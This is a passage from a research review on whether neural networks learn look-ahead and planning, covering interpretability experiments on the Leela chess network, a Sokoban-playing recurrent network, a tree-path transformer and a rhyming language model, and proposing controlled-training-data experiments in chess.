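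Cruz also found that L12H12 carries information mostly within each line, not between lines. In a few hand-made positions where two first moves both lead to mate, it connected squares from different lines. Such positions are rare enough that none turned up among the 4 million puzzles, and Leela sometimes played neither mating move.

### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

Sandmann and colleagues selected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favours the right move but the final output does not. They used essentially the same difficulty filter as Jenner and colleagues, and also required that Leela find the rest of the solution when given the first moves.

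An intermediate layer could favour the right move by luck, since preferences change a great deal from layer to layer and each puzzle gives many chances for this to happen. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the patching, ablation and probing experiments on these puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. By their criterion, which compares this effect with the effect of patching a random square, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

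They also tested whether the intermediate solution depended on this information. They took 2,068 puzzles that met their criterion for look-ahead and in which the right move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer. Cutting the single entry in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, and also cutting the corresponding entry in another head, L13H3, raised this to 44.4%. Cutting all of L12H12's other entries instead did so in 9.8%. These figures probably underestimate the dependence, because the information may also travel by other routes. But the right move often led only narrowly, with a median probability of 39%, so a small disturbance could displace it.

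Leela had the right move in these puzzles but didn't play it, apparently because it favoured quieter moves. Of the solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and 76.9% begin with a check, while Leela preferred a quiet move in 68.3% of the puzzles. In 63.4%, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step and lost its place only in the final sub-network. That sub-network cannot gather new information from other squares, so the move did not lose its place there because Leela had just looked further and found a defence.

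When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on these puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so the training target did not require the network to lose that move. A preference for quiet moves may still be useful in ordinary positions. When the different layers played complete games against each other, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without the last layer only 1670.

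### Steering against safe play

To find out whether a preference for safety causes these errors, Sandmann and colleagues first measured how the moves favoured by each layer affect features such as the safety of one's own king. For a feature c, they computed

Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the layer's probability for move m, the sum runs over all legal moves, and an older version of Stockfish supplies the values of c. Early and middle layers favour moves that threaten the opponent. Later layers give more weight to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

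They then added a fixed vector to the internal state after the second-to-last layer, in the direction that makes the network respond less to the opponent's threats. They had calculated this direction from ordinary positions, not puzzles. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it newly solved 519 and no longer solved 129, raising its score from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Random vectors helped much less.

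This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors, but it doesn't show that steering always uncovers a solution the network had already found. In the general set, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Most puzzle solutions are forcing moves, so a network that becomes more aggressive will solve more of them, with or without look-ahead. The altered boards from the patching experiments would be a useful check, because the same sacrifice looks good there but fails. If the network has computed the difference, it should still reject the sacrifice on those boards when steered.

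Even with this reservation, the results show that a wrong answer is weak evidence that look-ahead was absent. The figures for the general set imply that an intermediate layer had solved some 450 of the 1,140 puzzles Leela failed. A test that scores only the final move would count all of these as puzzles the network could not solve. In some of them, the network had information about the future move, which raised the right move's probability, but a preference for safety outweighed this information. p.b.'s objection still applies, since a learned preference could override a well-matched pattern just as easily as a calculated line.

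### No sign yet of many lines

The value head provides some evidence about whether the network compares lines. If a search finds one winning move, its evaluation of the position should be based on that move, however bad the others are. Sandmann and colleagues compared the value head's predicted chance of winning before and after the right move.

| | Solved puzzles | Puzzles lost in the later layers |
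|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Predicted win before the move | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Average after Leela's possible moves, weighted by their probabilities | 70.4% | 23.0% |
| Predicted win after the right move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

In the second group, the value head rates the position highly after the right move, but its estimate before the move is far lower and close to the weighted average. If Leela had successfully compared lines, that earlier estimate should have been nearer 76%. Leela gets these puzzles wrong, so they are weak evidence of its best performance, but even in the puzzles it solves, the first estimate is well below the value after the right move.

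The patching and probing experiments were poorly suited to detecting a wide search. Jenner et al. and Sandmann et al. used the known solution to choose which squares to patch and what to probe for. Cruz added one alternative line in a few hundred puzzles. If Leela's network had examined ten other lines before settling on the knight move, these measurements would not have detected them.

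## Where has learned planning been demonstrated most fully?

The fullest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. In 2019, DeepMind researchers concluded from a network's behaviour that it had learned to plan. Others later read the network's planned routes from its internal state, changed them, and traced some of the weights that build them. The experiments on Leela have not gone as far.

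### A puzzle that punishes short-sighted moves

The version of Sokoban in these studies has four boxes, four targets and some walls in a playing area of 8 by 8 squares. The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there. A single wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before this becomes apparent.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on 900,000 such levels by reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to reward. The network earned points for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and lost a little with every step. The training was "model-free", meaning the researchers gave the network neither a simulator of the game nor a planning procedure.

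Their best-known design is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. To update a square, a layer mainly uses the numbers for that square and its immediate neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, reusing the same weights, so each move gets nine layers of computation. It also keeps its internal state from one move to the next, so it can continue work it began earlier. Leela's network doesn't repeat its layers or keep its internal state between moves.

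### Signs of planning in behaviour

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects, not by what happens inside the network. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly few examples, and perform better when given more time to compute.

The DRC did well on all of these. It solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for a network with a built-in simulation of future moves. After training on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer and no repeats. The full network lost only 3.5% of its performance when it was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven.

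To test the effect of time, the researchers made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The network received the same picture at each of these steps, so it gained computation but no new information. This raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A recurrent network without the board-shaped memory showed no such gain.

The last result is the most suggestive of planning, because a lookup table gains nothing from processing the same position twice. But extra time would help any process that needs several rounds to reach a stable result. The DRC starts each level with an empty memory, and information about a distant wall or target may need several rounds to spread along a winding corridor. A network could use those rounds to recognise a large pattern more reliably without forming a plan.

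Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, retrained the same design and studied the effect of extra time more closely. Six steps of waiting raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the gain shrank slightly beyond sixteen steps. Levels that needed more waiting tended to have longer solutions. When the network solved a level only with extra time, its failed attempts without that time pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The wait often prevented an early push that put a box on a target but made the level unsolvable.

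They also found that the waiting time each level needed was only weakly related to the work done by A\*, a standard search program that first explores the positions with the shortest estimated total route. If the network searches, it does not seem to search the way A\* does.

### Reading a plan from the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC and asked what it represents about the future. They guessed that it would store a plan square by square, and defined two labels for each square:

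- the direction from which the player will next step onto it, or "never"
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, or "never"

They trained small probes to predict these labels. The probe for each square received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, so it could not compute a route from the rest of the board. These probes did far better than probes given the square's visible contents instead. When the predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

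Taufeeque and colleagues found similar representations. They scored their probes by F1, which combines how often a predicted label is right with how often the probe finds a label that applies. Accuracy would be misleading because boxes never cross most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would score well. On difficult levels, the F1 score was 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for player directions. The box probe found at least 90% of the pushes 50 steps before they happened.

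The predictions also changed as a developing plan should, which matters because being able to predict a move this far ahead doesn't show how the network arrived at it. When Bush and colleagues made the player wait for five steps, the decoded arrows came steadily closer to the route the player eventually took. In some levels an obvious route appeared first, and then a longer one that worked replaced it. Paths seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. These last observations come from selected examples, and Bush and colleagues call them qualitative.

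Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies with clearer representations of future moves gained more from extra time. This links the behavioural sign to the decoded plan, although two abilities that improve together during training need not depend on each other.

### Changing the plan

A network can represent a solution without acting on it, as Leela's unplayed puzzle solutions show. Bush and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the decoded plan would change the player's route.

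The experimenters designed levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. Each probe had learned a direction in the network's internal state for each label. The experimenters added the direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and one arrow pointing towards the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the player completed the level by the long route. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

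| Route and type of edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, directions from probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, directions from probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits matter because any disturbance might make the network take the long route by accident. Their success varied widely between directions, but on average they did much worse than edits along the probes' directions.

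The edits blocked the short route and pointed only to the beginning of the long one, so the network had to supply the rest. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan after the edit follows the long route. This is stronger evidence than the patching experiments on Leela provide, because Bush and colleagues put in a different plan and got the matching behaviour. The Leela experiments showed only that damaging information about a future move makes the right first move less likely.

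These levels were simple. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to alter single steps in difficult levels, the results were weaker. Editing a box's direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, rising to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and required only one to work without obviously trapping the box. For the player's direction, the rates were 7.1% and 20.7%.

The network often resisted edits that would have ruined the level, and usually returned to a better route once the edits stopped. A network that checks where its plan leads would probably behave this way, but Taufeeque and colleagues suggest it happened because they had edited only one square and the others still held information about the old plan.

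### Walking in circles to gain time

The DRC sometimes makes the player walk in a loop without touching a box. Each step lowers the score, so this looks like a mistake. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such loops in medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps.

The researchers suspected that the loops give the network time to work on its plan. On hard levels, the F1 score of the decoded plan was about 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at similar moments without a loop. The score improved by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 points per step at other times. When the researchers made the player wait six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared.

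They also replaced loops with waits of the same length. In at least 60% of levels, the player then followed the same route as before for at least 30 steps. The network apparently needed the time that most loops provided, rather than the movement.

These loops are this work's closest equivalent to reaction times, which cannot be measured in Leela. The network takes more steps before committing itself when its plan is poor, and the plan improves during those steps. The probes therefore add to the original 2019 result, which showed only that extra computation time helped, by showing what changed during that time.

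### How a route grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to explain how the network constructs these plans. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers, called channels, for each square. The researchers found that many of these 96 channels directly represent a future move, so they no longer needed probes. If a channel for "box moves right" is strongly active at a square, the network's plan includes pushing a box right from there.

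Suppose a box stands in column 2 of an open row and its target is in column 5. The player has to push it right from columns 2, 3 and 4. The network builds this route roughly as follows:

1. The picture of the board activates the "right" channel near the box and near the target.
2. One set of weights copies the activity forwards, from column 2 to column 3 and then to column 4.
3. Another set copies it backwards from the target, from column 4 to column 3 and then to column 2.
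4. Negative signals from the target and from the square the box occupies stop the path from running past either end.

Other weights let a path turn, for example by passing activity from the "right" channel to the "down" channel. They are weaker than the weights for going straight, so paths tend to turn only when they cannot continue straight.

The weights that extend a path also remove routes that fail. Walls produce negative values, and the weights carry these values back along the path. In one example, a path growing backwards from a target goes straight on at a junction, turns later, and runs into a wall. The negative value spreads back towards the junction, the path weakens, and another branch replaces it. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network did not backtrack and settled on a plan that went through the wall.

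The channels for two routes suppress each other when the routes leave the same square in different directions. To show this, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were active at first, then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

Some squares appear in the plan twice because two boxes will cross them in different directions. The network stores the later push in a separate set of long-term channels, where the earlier push does not suppress it. Once the first box has passed, the later push moves into the short-term channels.

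Several of these mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points, so they are not specific to one training run.

### How much of the network does this explain?

Of the 96 channels, Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 as parts of the plan: 20 for boxes, 10 for the player and 29 that combine several directions. Another 16 represent the next action or objects such as targets. They could not interpret the remaining 21, or 22% of the total.

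To check the classification, they erased what the 59 plan channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute what it could from the latest picture. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased random sets of 37 plan channels, which reduced it by 41.3%.

Editing the box and player channels together changed the next action as intended in 88.1% of cases. Editing only the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than with the earlier probe. Editing only the player channels worked in 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the remaining failures partly to the player channels mattering only when the player is not pushing a box.

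These figures do not measure how much of the network's behaviour the account explains. Measuring that would require running the described procedure by itself and counting how often it chose the same moves as the network. The labels also describe the channels imperfectly. Values from a simple model based on the visible board and future moves correlated at 0.66 with the activity of the box channels and at 0.48 with that of the combined ones. Taufeeque and colleagues treat these correlations as lower limits, because such a model cannot capture rejected routes or plans that are still developing.

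A test on larger boards gives better support for the procedure. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer wall. With a simpler output stage that could handle other sizes, it solved long zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed at 16 by 16, however much extra time it had. If the paths were fading before they connected, stronger extension weights should help. Multiplying these weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25, and a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40 by 40 level.

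Memorised routes could hardly explain this, because the network had never seen routes of that length and the researchers did not teach it any. They strengthened one small step that the network applies repeatedly. The design of the DRC guarantees that the same weights apply at every square, but the network learned in training to use them to extend paths.

### Does the network search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search by comparing the predicted outcomes of several plans. They had not found two plans represented at once, or a separate value for each plan.

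The later work found competing routes in the same set of channels, and a mechanism that chooses between them. It also found something like a value, in that a route receives support from both ends if it reaches its target and loses activity if it hits a wall. This counts as search in a modest sense, since the network represents more than one route and drops some because of where they lead.

This form of search is limited, though. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that one connects first, not because a path's strength measures its length, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer one. The network also compares paths square by square, which doesn't require scoring two complete solutions to the level.

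The network's routes for individual boxes can conflict. In one training level, it repeatedly pushes a box onto a target, then removes it to make room for another. Each route is sensible by itself, but a search that represented whole future positions would detect that the target was already occupied. Taufeeque and colleagues report that such cases are rare and that the network usually handles interactions between boxes.

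They also call the network a "mesa-optimizer", a term from AI safety for a system that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence that the network builds and selects routes is stronger than the evidence that it has a goal in any richer sense. They infer its value function from how activity spreads along the routes, and acknowledge that this function differs in several ways from an ordinary estimate of future reward.

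### Sokoban without a loop

The DRC's loop makes planning easier but may not be essential. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a conventional image-processing network that passes each image through its layers once and carries nothing over from earlier images. It had more than twice as many parameters as the DRC but solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with the DRC's 76.6%.

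A probe could predict future box pushes from the network's activations with an F1 score of 84.5%, and it predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. Separate probes for each layer showed that the plan improved through the early and middle layers. The plan did not improve over the course of a game level, because the network had to recompute it at every step.

So a single pass can produce a representation of a long route. However, these measurements concern prediction and do not show that the ResNet extends and prunes paths as the DRC does.

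Guez and colleagues had found another sign that extra layers can replace repeated use of the same layers. A version of their network with nine different layers and no repeats learned more slowly at first, but eventually solved 94% of the medium levels, compared with 91.5% for three layers repeated three times. The nine-layer version still kept its memory between moves, so it was not a single-pass network in the same sense as Leela's.

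### Working backwards through a tree

A small transformer is a clearer example of a step repeated without a loop. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a six-layer network to find paths in trees with 16 points. The input lists the tree's connections in random order, then gives the goal and the starting point. The network writes the path one point per forward pass.

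Take a smaller tree with these connections:

1 → 2, 1 → 3, 2 → 4, 2 → 5, 3 → 6, 3 → 7

The start is 1 and the goal is 5. Working forwards, the network would have to choose between 2 and 3 without knowing which leads to 5. Working backwards, it has no choice to make:

1. It finds the connection that ends at 5, which is 2 → 5, so the path must pass through 2.
2. It finds the connection that ends at 2, which is 1 → 2.
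3. This connection begins at the current point, so the next point to write is 2.

The first layer brings together the two ends of each connection, so that an attention head in a later layer can look up a connection by its end and copy its beginning. Each further layer can take another step back towards the start. Brinkmann and colleagues supported this account with probes and with interventions on the intermediate results.

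The number of layers limits how far the network can work back from the goal in this way. For longer paths, the network also works back from other points in the tree in parallel, stores the partial paths at token positions it does not otherwise need, and joins them in later layers. It also has a simpler rule that lowers the score of any dead end directly below the current point, unless that dead end is the goal.

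However, the main procedure does not have to compare alternatives, because every node in a tree has only one parent. In chess, many moves can lead to a mating position, and the opponent can play to avoid it.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Large language models write one token at a time, but sometimes prepare for a word that comes much later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. In their main example, the first line is about someone who sees a carrot and has to grab it, and the model's second line ends with "rabbit".

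The researchers broke the model's internal state into features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green" and ended with it.

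The edits changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The model was therefore looking ahead, using a representation of a future word to choose the words before it.

Two candidate words were active in the experiment, but a simple association with the sound of "grab it" and the subject of carrots could have activated them. Ordinary next-word prediction could then steer the line towards whichever word was more active. The experiment is not evidence of a search tree, because it does not show the model drafting a line for each word and choosing the better one.

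The Anthropic study also doesn't show how often models plan in this way. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that its explanations are local, meaning they hold for the particular prompts the researchers examined. An analysis of the weights, like the one of the Sokoban network, can apply to every input.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tested a smaller model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They counted a case as planning only if the model represented a later word in advance and that representation influenced the words leading up to it. On the rhyming task, Gemma found its rhyme without planning, so a good rhyme, like a good chess move, does not prove planning. On programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even when the tasks were similar.

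### Four points of comparison

| Network | Loop or single pass | Future states represented | Alternatives compared | Reusable step identified | Behaviour changed by editing the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban DRC | Loops and keeps a memory | Future pushes and steps for each square | Yes, between competing routes | Yes, extending a path by one square | Yes, the player takes the new route |
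| Tree transformer | Single pass for each point | Points on the path | Little need, since each point has one parent | Yes, following one connection backwards | Interventions support the intermediate steps |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Single pass for each token | A later word | Two candidates active, no comparison of outcomes shown | No | Yes, the line leads to the new word |
| Leela | Single pass | Squares of later moves | Unclear | Partly, in shared attention heads | Damage lowers the right move's probability |

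The loop gives researchers studying the Sokoban network two advantages over those who study Leela. They can give the network more time and watch the plan change, and they can look for one set of weights that does the same job in every round. A single-pass transformer would need a separate copy of those weights in each layer.

Plans in Sokoban are also easier to study. Because there is no opponent, the network can store much of a solution as arrows on the current board, and researchers could guess in advance where to look for them. Such arrows would be much less useful in chess, because every move can open or close lines for other pieces and the opponent makes half the moves.

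## How could controlled training data separate search from pattern recognition?

An experimenter who trains a network from scratch knows what its training games contained, whereas people who explain Leela's play by patterns have to guess. In the LessWrong discussion, p.b. described a thought experiment that uses this knowledge, and it would be practical to run with small networks.

### Familiar moves, missing mates

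One network learns to choose the best move and to predict, from the same positions, whether the side to move can force checkmate. The experimenter picks a motif, such as the knight sacrifice on g6, and removes positions containing it from the training data for the mate task only. The network still learns to play the sacrifice, but it never sees a label showing that the sacrifice leads to mate.

After training, the experimenter checks the network's mate predictions in new positions with the same sacrifice. A network that works through its own predicted moves can find the mate, because it can predict the knight move, the pawn capture and the rook move, and has learned from many other mates to recognise the final position as checkmate. A network that relies on stored associations has linked this arrangement of pieces to a knight move, but never to mate. p.b. expected such a network to predict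 few or none of these mates, and would have taken that result to mean that the network had not learned to look ahead.

The new experiment avoids p.b.'s objection to the patching experiments on Leela, which was that any network that plays the sacrifice needs information about h4. It lets the network have that information and tests whether the network can use it to answer a question for which its training data contained no examples of this motif.

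### How much do the two outputs share?

Jenner expected success with a narrow motif and was less sure about a broad one, but he replied that the network's design would matter too. Even with a broad motif, he thought success was plausible if both outputs were simple heads on one shared network. He thought it was less likely the more computation each output did separately.

Sharing makes the result harder to interpret. With two entirely separate networks, the one that predicts mates would never be trained on the motif, so it could not use what the other had learned about the moves. But if the outputs share nearly everything, the mate output may predict the mate correctly without following any moves. Suppose that most sacrifices the network scores highly end in mate. The mate output can learn this from the other motifs, and it will then predict mate after the knight sacrifice simply because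 the network scores that move highly.

The experimenter can check for this shortcut with positions in which the sacrifice is still the best move but wins only the enemy queen. A network that uses the shortcut will wrongly predict mate there too. The experimenter could also train versions in which each output has several layers of its own, to see whether success declines as Jenner's reply implies.

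### Four groups of networks

The data set by Ruoss and colleagues would be a practical starting point. It is public, and a network with only 9 million parameters solved 88.9% of puzzles after training on it. The experimenter would have to build a version with two outputs and run Stockfish again to find the length of each mate, which the existing labels don't record.

A usable version of the experiment needs four groups of networks:

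| Group | Data for choosing moves | Data for predicting mate | What the group measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | Everything | Everything | How well the network can do |
| Mate labels removed | Everything | Motif missing | Whether knowledge of the moves carries over |
| Removed from both tasks | Motif missing | Motif missing | What other positions teach about the motif |
| Random removal | Everything | Equal number of random positions missing | The effect of having less data |

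The random positions should be forced mates of about the same length as those in the motif. If the experimenter drew them from the whole data set, few would be mates, whereas removing the motif makes mates rarer and could make the network less likely to predict mates of any kind.

The experimenter also has to remove positions in which the motif fails. Suppose the experimenter removes every knight sacrifice that works but keeps those in which a bishop blocks the rook's check. Every remaining example of the motif is then labelled "no mate". A network that learns from these labels will predict no mate in the test, and its failure won't show whether it can look ahead.

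The test should include failed versions, since a network that always predicts mate would otherwise get a perfect score. The experimenter could set each network's threshold so that it wrongly predicts mate in 5% of the failed versions, then count the real mates it detects. The experimenter should also confirm that networks trained without the mate labels still play the sacrifice as often as those trained on the full data. If they don't, they may have missed the mate because they no longer predict the moves.

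Mészáros and colleagues removed boards with extra pieces from their training data, but they don't report training a second network on all the boards for comparison. The small gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar puzzles therefore doesn't measure the effect of the missing data.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that networks with full data detect 90% of the mates in the removed motif. Networks that lack the motif in both tasks detect 20%, which they owe to other positions. Networks that lack only the mate labels detect 76%. The share of the missing ability that carries over from the moves is then

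(76 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 56 / 70 = 80%

If the networks with random removals detect 89%, the loss of data hardly matters and the figure stands. If they detect only 80%, then 10 of the 14 points between 90% and 76% probably come from having fewer mate labels of any kind. Comparing only networks that lost the same number of mate labels gives

(76 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 56 / 60 ≈ 93%

Both figures would count against p.b.'s expectation, provided that the shortcut through the move scores has been excluded.

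The experimenter needs several seeds in each group because two networks trained on identical data can end up with different abilities. Suppose results within each group vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s points, and the experimenter trains n networks per group. If F is the result with full data, N the result with the motif removed from both tasks, and t the share that carries over, the standard error of t is roughly

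s · √(1 + t² + (1 − t)²) / ((F − N) · √n)

With s = 6 and one network per group, this is about 11 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 100%. With five networks per group, it falls to about 5 points, and the plausible range narrows to between 70% and 90%.

The individual results also matter. Five networks that detect 73%, 75%, 76%, 77% and 79% of the mates average 76%, and so do five that detect 41%, 72%, 88%, 89% and 90%. In the first group, training reliably produces a network that carries most of its knowledge over. In the second, it usually does, but one seed produced a network that relies much more on the missing labels. An experimenter who had trained only that network would have reported that 30% carried over.

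### How the removed information gets back in

To remove a motif, the experimenter has to find every position that contains it. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a tool from Lichess that follows the principal variation and detects named mates, such as the back-row, smothered and hook mates. The tool misses mates that occur only in side lines. For example, the defender may be able to avoid a back-row mate by giving up a rook. The mate is then the reason the rook is lost, but it never appears in the principal variation. Such positions would stay in the data, and the network would learn about the motif from them.

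Mirrored positions also cause leakage. The same sacrifice works on the other side of the board, with the king on a8, the knight landing on b6 and the rook mating on a4. Both versions can also occur with the colours reversed. Removing only the original leaves the other three versions, and a network that has learned that chess is nearly symmetrical can transfer the answer from them without working through any moves.

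Later positions from the same game are harder to deal with. Once the pawn has captured the knight, White has a mate in one, and this board differs from the original by only a few squares. Leaving it in the training data gives the network a strong hint. But a network that looks ahead must be able to recognise the final mate, so the experimenter can't remove every rook mate on the h-column. A reasonable compromise is to remove the positions that follow the sacrifice and keep similar mates that came about in other ways.

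Game results can almost completely replace the missing labels. A player who finds the sacrifice nearly always wins, so a network trained on results, like Leela's value head, would still learn that these positions are winning. The experimenter should therefore withhold results and evaluations wherever mate labels are missing. Leela's move labels can also reveal a mate, because a search that has found one concentrates its visits on one move. Labels that give only the best move don't reveal this concentration.

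The effect of such leaks can be measured. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess networks without ever scoring their replies to check. The networks still learned something about king safety from other positions. That contribution fell by an estimated 63% when Marosi and Antal also stopped scoring moves on boards where the king was not in check but some move would expose it. Removing two random sets of positions reduced it by 33% and 19%. Training on positions closely related to a motif can therefore teach a network much of what the experimenter meant to withhold.

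### From one blocked mate to all of them

Jenner's example of a bishop that blocks a rook's mate, a fact that a network could learn more or less broadly, suggests repeating the experiment with a wider and wider gap in the mate labels:

| Removed from the mate labels | Closest examples that remain |
|---|---|
| A rook on h4 gives an apparent mate, but a bishop blocks on h6 | The same block with the rook on h3 |
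| Any blocked rook mate on the h-column | Blocked rook mates on other columns |
| Any blocked rook mate | Blocked mates by bishops and queens |
| All blocked mates | None, though the move data still contain blocked checks |

For each row, the test would use pairs of boards that differ only in whether the block is possible. The network would have to predict mate on one and not on the other.

Success in the first row would be weak evidence of search, because a rule about rooks anywhere on the h-column would also cover the missing case. The result would also be imprecise. If networks trained without the motif in either task score 84%, they are only 6 points below the 90% reached with full data. With five seeds per group and the same variation as before, the standard error of the share that carries over would be about 58 percentage points.

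The last row has the opposite problem. With every blocked mate missing, the mate output can fit all its remaining labels without accounting for blocks. A network that follows the moves might therefore still misjudge the final position, so we could conclude little about look-ahead from a failure. Success would be impressive, since the network would have to apply what it learned about blocking from the move task.

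The two middle rows are probably the most useful, and the trend across rows matters more than any single score. p.b. holds that look-ahead doesn't depend on how broad a motif is, so a network that calculates in p.b.'s sense should do almost equally well across rows until it can no longer judge the final position. A network with rules of moderate breadth should do well up to some row and then fail. That result would fit Jenner's view that Leela lies somewhere between a lookup table and a full search, and the row where performance dropped would show how far the network's rules extend.

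### Depth and unfamiliarity

In the extreme case Jenner described, a network relies purely on search, and its performance depends only on some simple measure of difficulty, such as the length of the line or the number of replies. This suggests varying the length of the mate and the familiarity of the motif separately.

A network that follows a line step by step has a chance of going wrong at each step. If it predicts each half-move correctly 95% of the time, it gets through the three half-moves of a mate in two with probability 0.95³, or 86%, and through the seven of a mate in four with probability 0.95⁷, or 70%. Removing the mate labels for a motif should make little difference, because the network can still predict the moves. For a network that relies on patterns, the missing labels should matter much more than the length. The following numbers, again invented, show the contrast:

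| | Mate in two | Mate in four |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, familiar motif | 86% | 70% |
| Step by step, motif missing from mate labels | 84% | 68% |
| Patterns, familiar motif | 86% | 80% |
| Patterns, motif missing from mate labels | 30% | 26% |

The results favour look-ahead if performance declines as mates get longer but stays steady on the motif missing from the training data. The decline alone isn't enough, because longer mates may be rarer in the training data and depend on more squares, which would also make them harder for a network that relies on patterns. Success on one narrow motif doesn't show how the network handles longer lines or larger gaps in its data.

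The unfamiliarity must not affect the moves themselves. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) grades positions by their likely distance from training data. Some positions come from a systematic exploration of the opening, others from ten random moves by each side, and the most unfamiliar have ten pieces per side placed at random. These grades help check that a network has not memorised its test positions, but failure on a random board is as ambiguous as failure in Chess960. Removing only mate labels from the training data avoids this ambiguity.

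Leela sometimes missed both mates in Cruz's handmade positions. This is weak evidence that Leela relies on patterns, because we would then expect it to fail at short lines in unusual positions. But there were only a few positions, and nobody controlled what Leela had seen in training.

Even a clear success would show look-ahead, not search, because the network could succeed by following one line. To test for search, the experimenter could remove a combination of motifs from the training data. Suppose Black has two replies, and White mates with the rook after one and with the queen after the other. The training data would contain labelled examples of each mate separately, but no position that requires both. The experimenter would then compare the network's predictions on boards where both replies lose and boards where one reply saves Black. A network that follows only the most likely reply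 will often predict mate even when the other reply saves Black, whereas a network that examines both should predict mate only when both lose.

### The nearest published experiments

Nobody seems to have published a run of p.b.'s experiment on chess. Something like the removal of a motif happened by accident in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), where researchers trained a network to compose puzzles and rewarded it for surprising ones. The network never produced Anastasia's mate, the double bishop mate or the hook mate. None of the training examples of these mates had scored as surprising enough to count, so they were effectively missing from its training. But the network wasn't rewarded for composing such puzzles, so we can't conclude from their absence that it would have failed to solve one.

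Marosi and Antal ran the closest deliberate test. They trained networks to predict the next move in Lichess games, and some of the networks saw only games without checks. At the first check in a new game, these networks' top-ranked legal reply matched the move actually played 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for networks trained on all the data. They were much worse than the other networks at avoiding illegal replies. In a similar experiment, where the games included checks but training ignored the replies to them, one network gave almost half of its probability to moves that would have been legal if its king had not been in check.

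To test whether the rankings depended on the board, Marosi and Antal used pairs of positions in which the same two quiet moves swap roles, so that the legal one on the first board is illegal on the second. A network that always preferred the same move would score zero, because it would be wrong on one board in every pair. Networks that had never trained on a check preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs at the smallest size tested and 78% at the largest. Networks trained on all the data did so in 93–97% of pairs.

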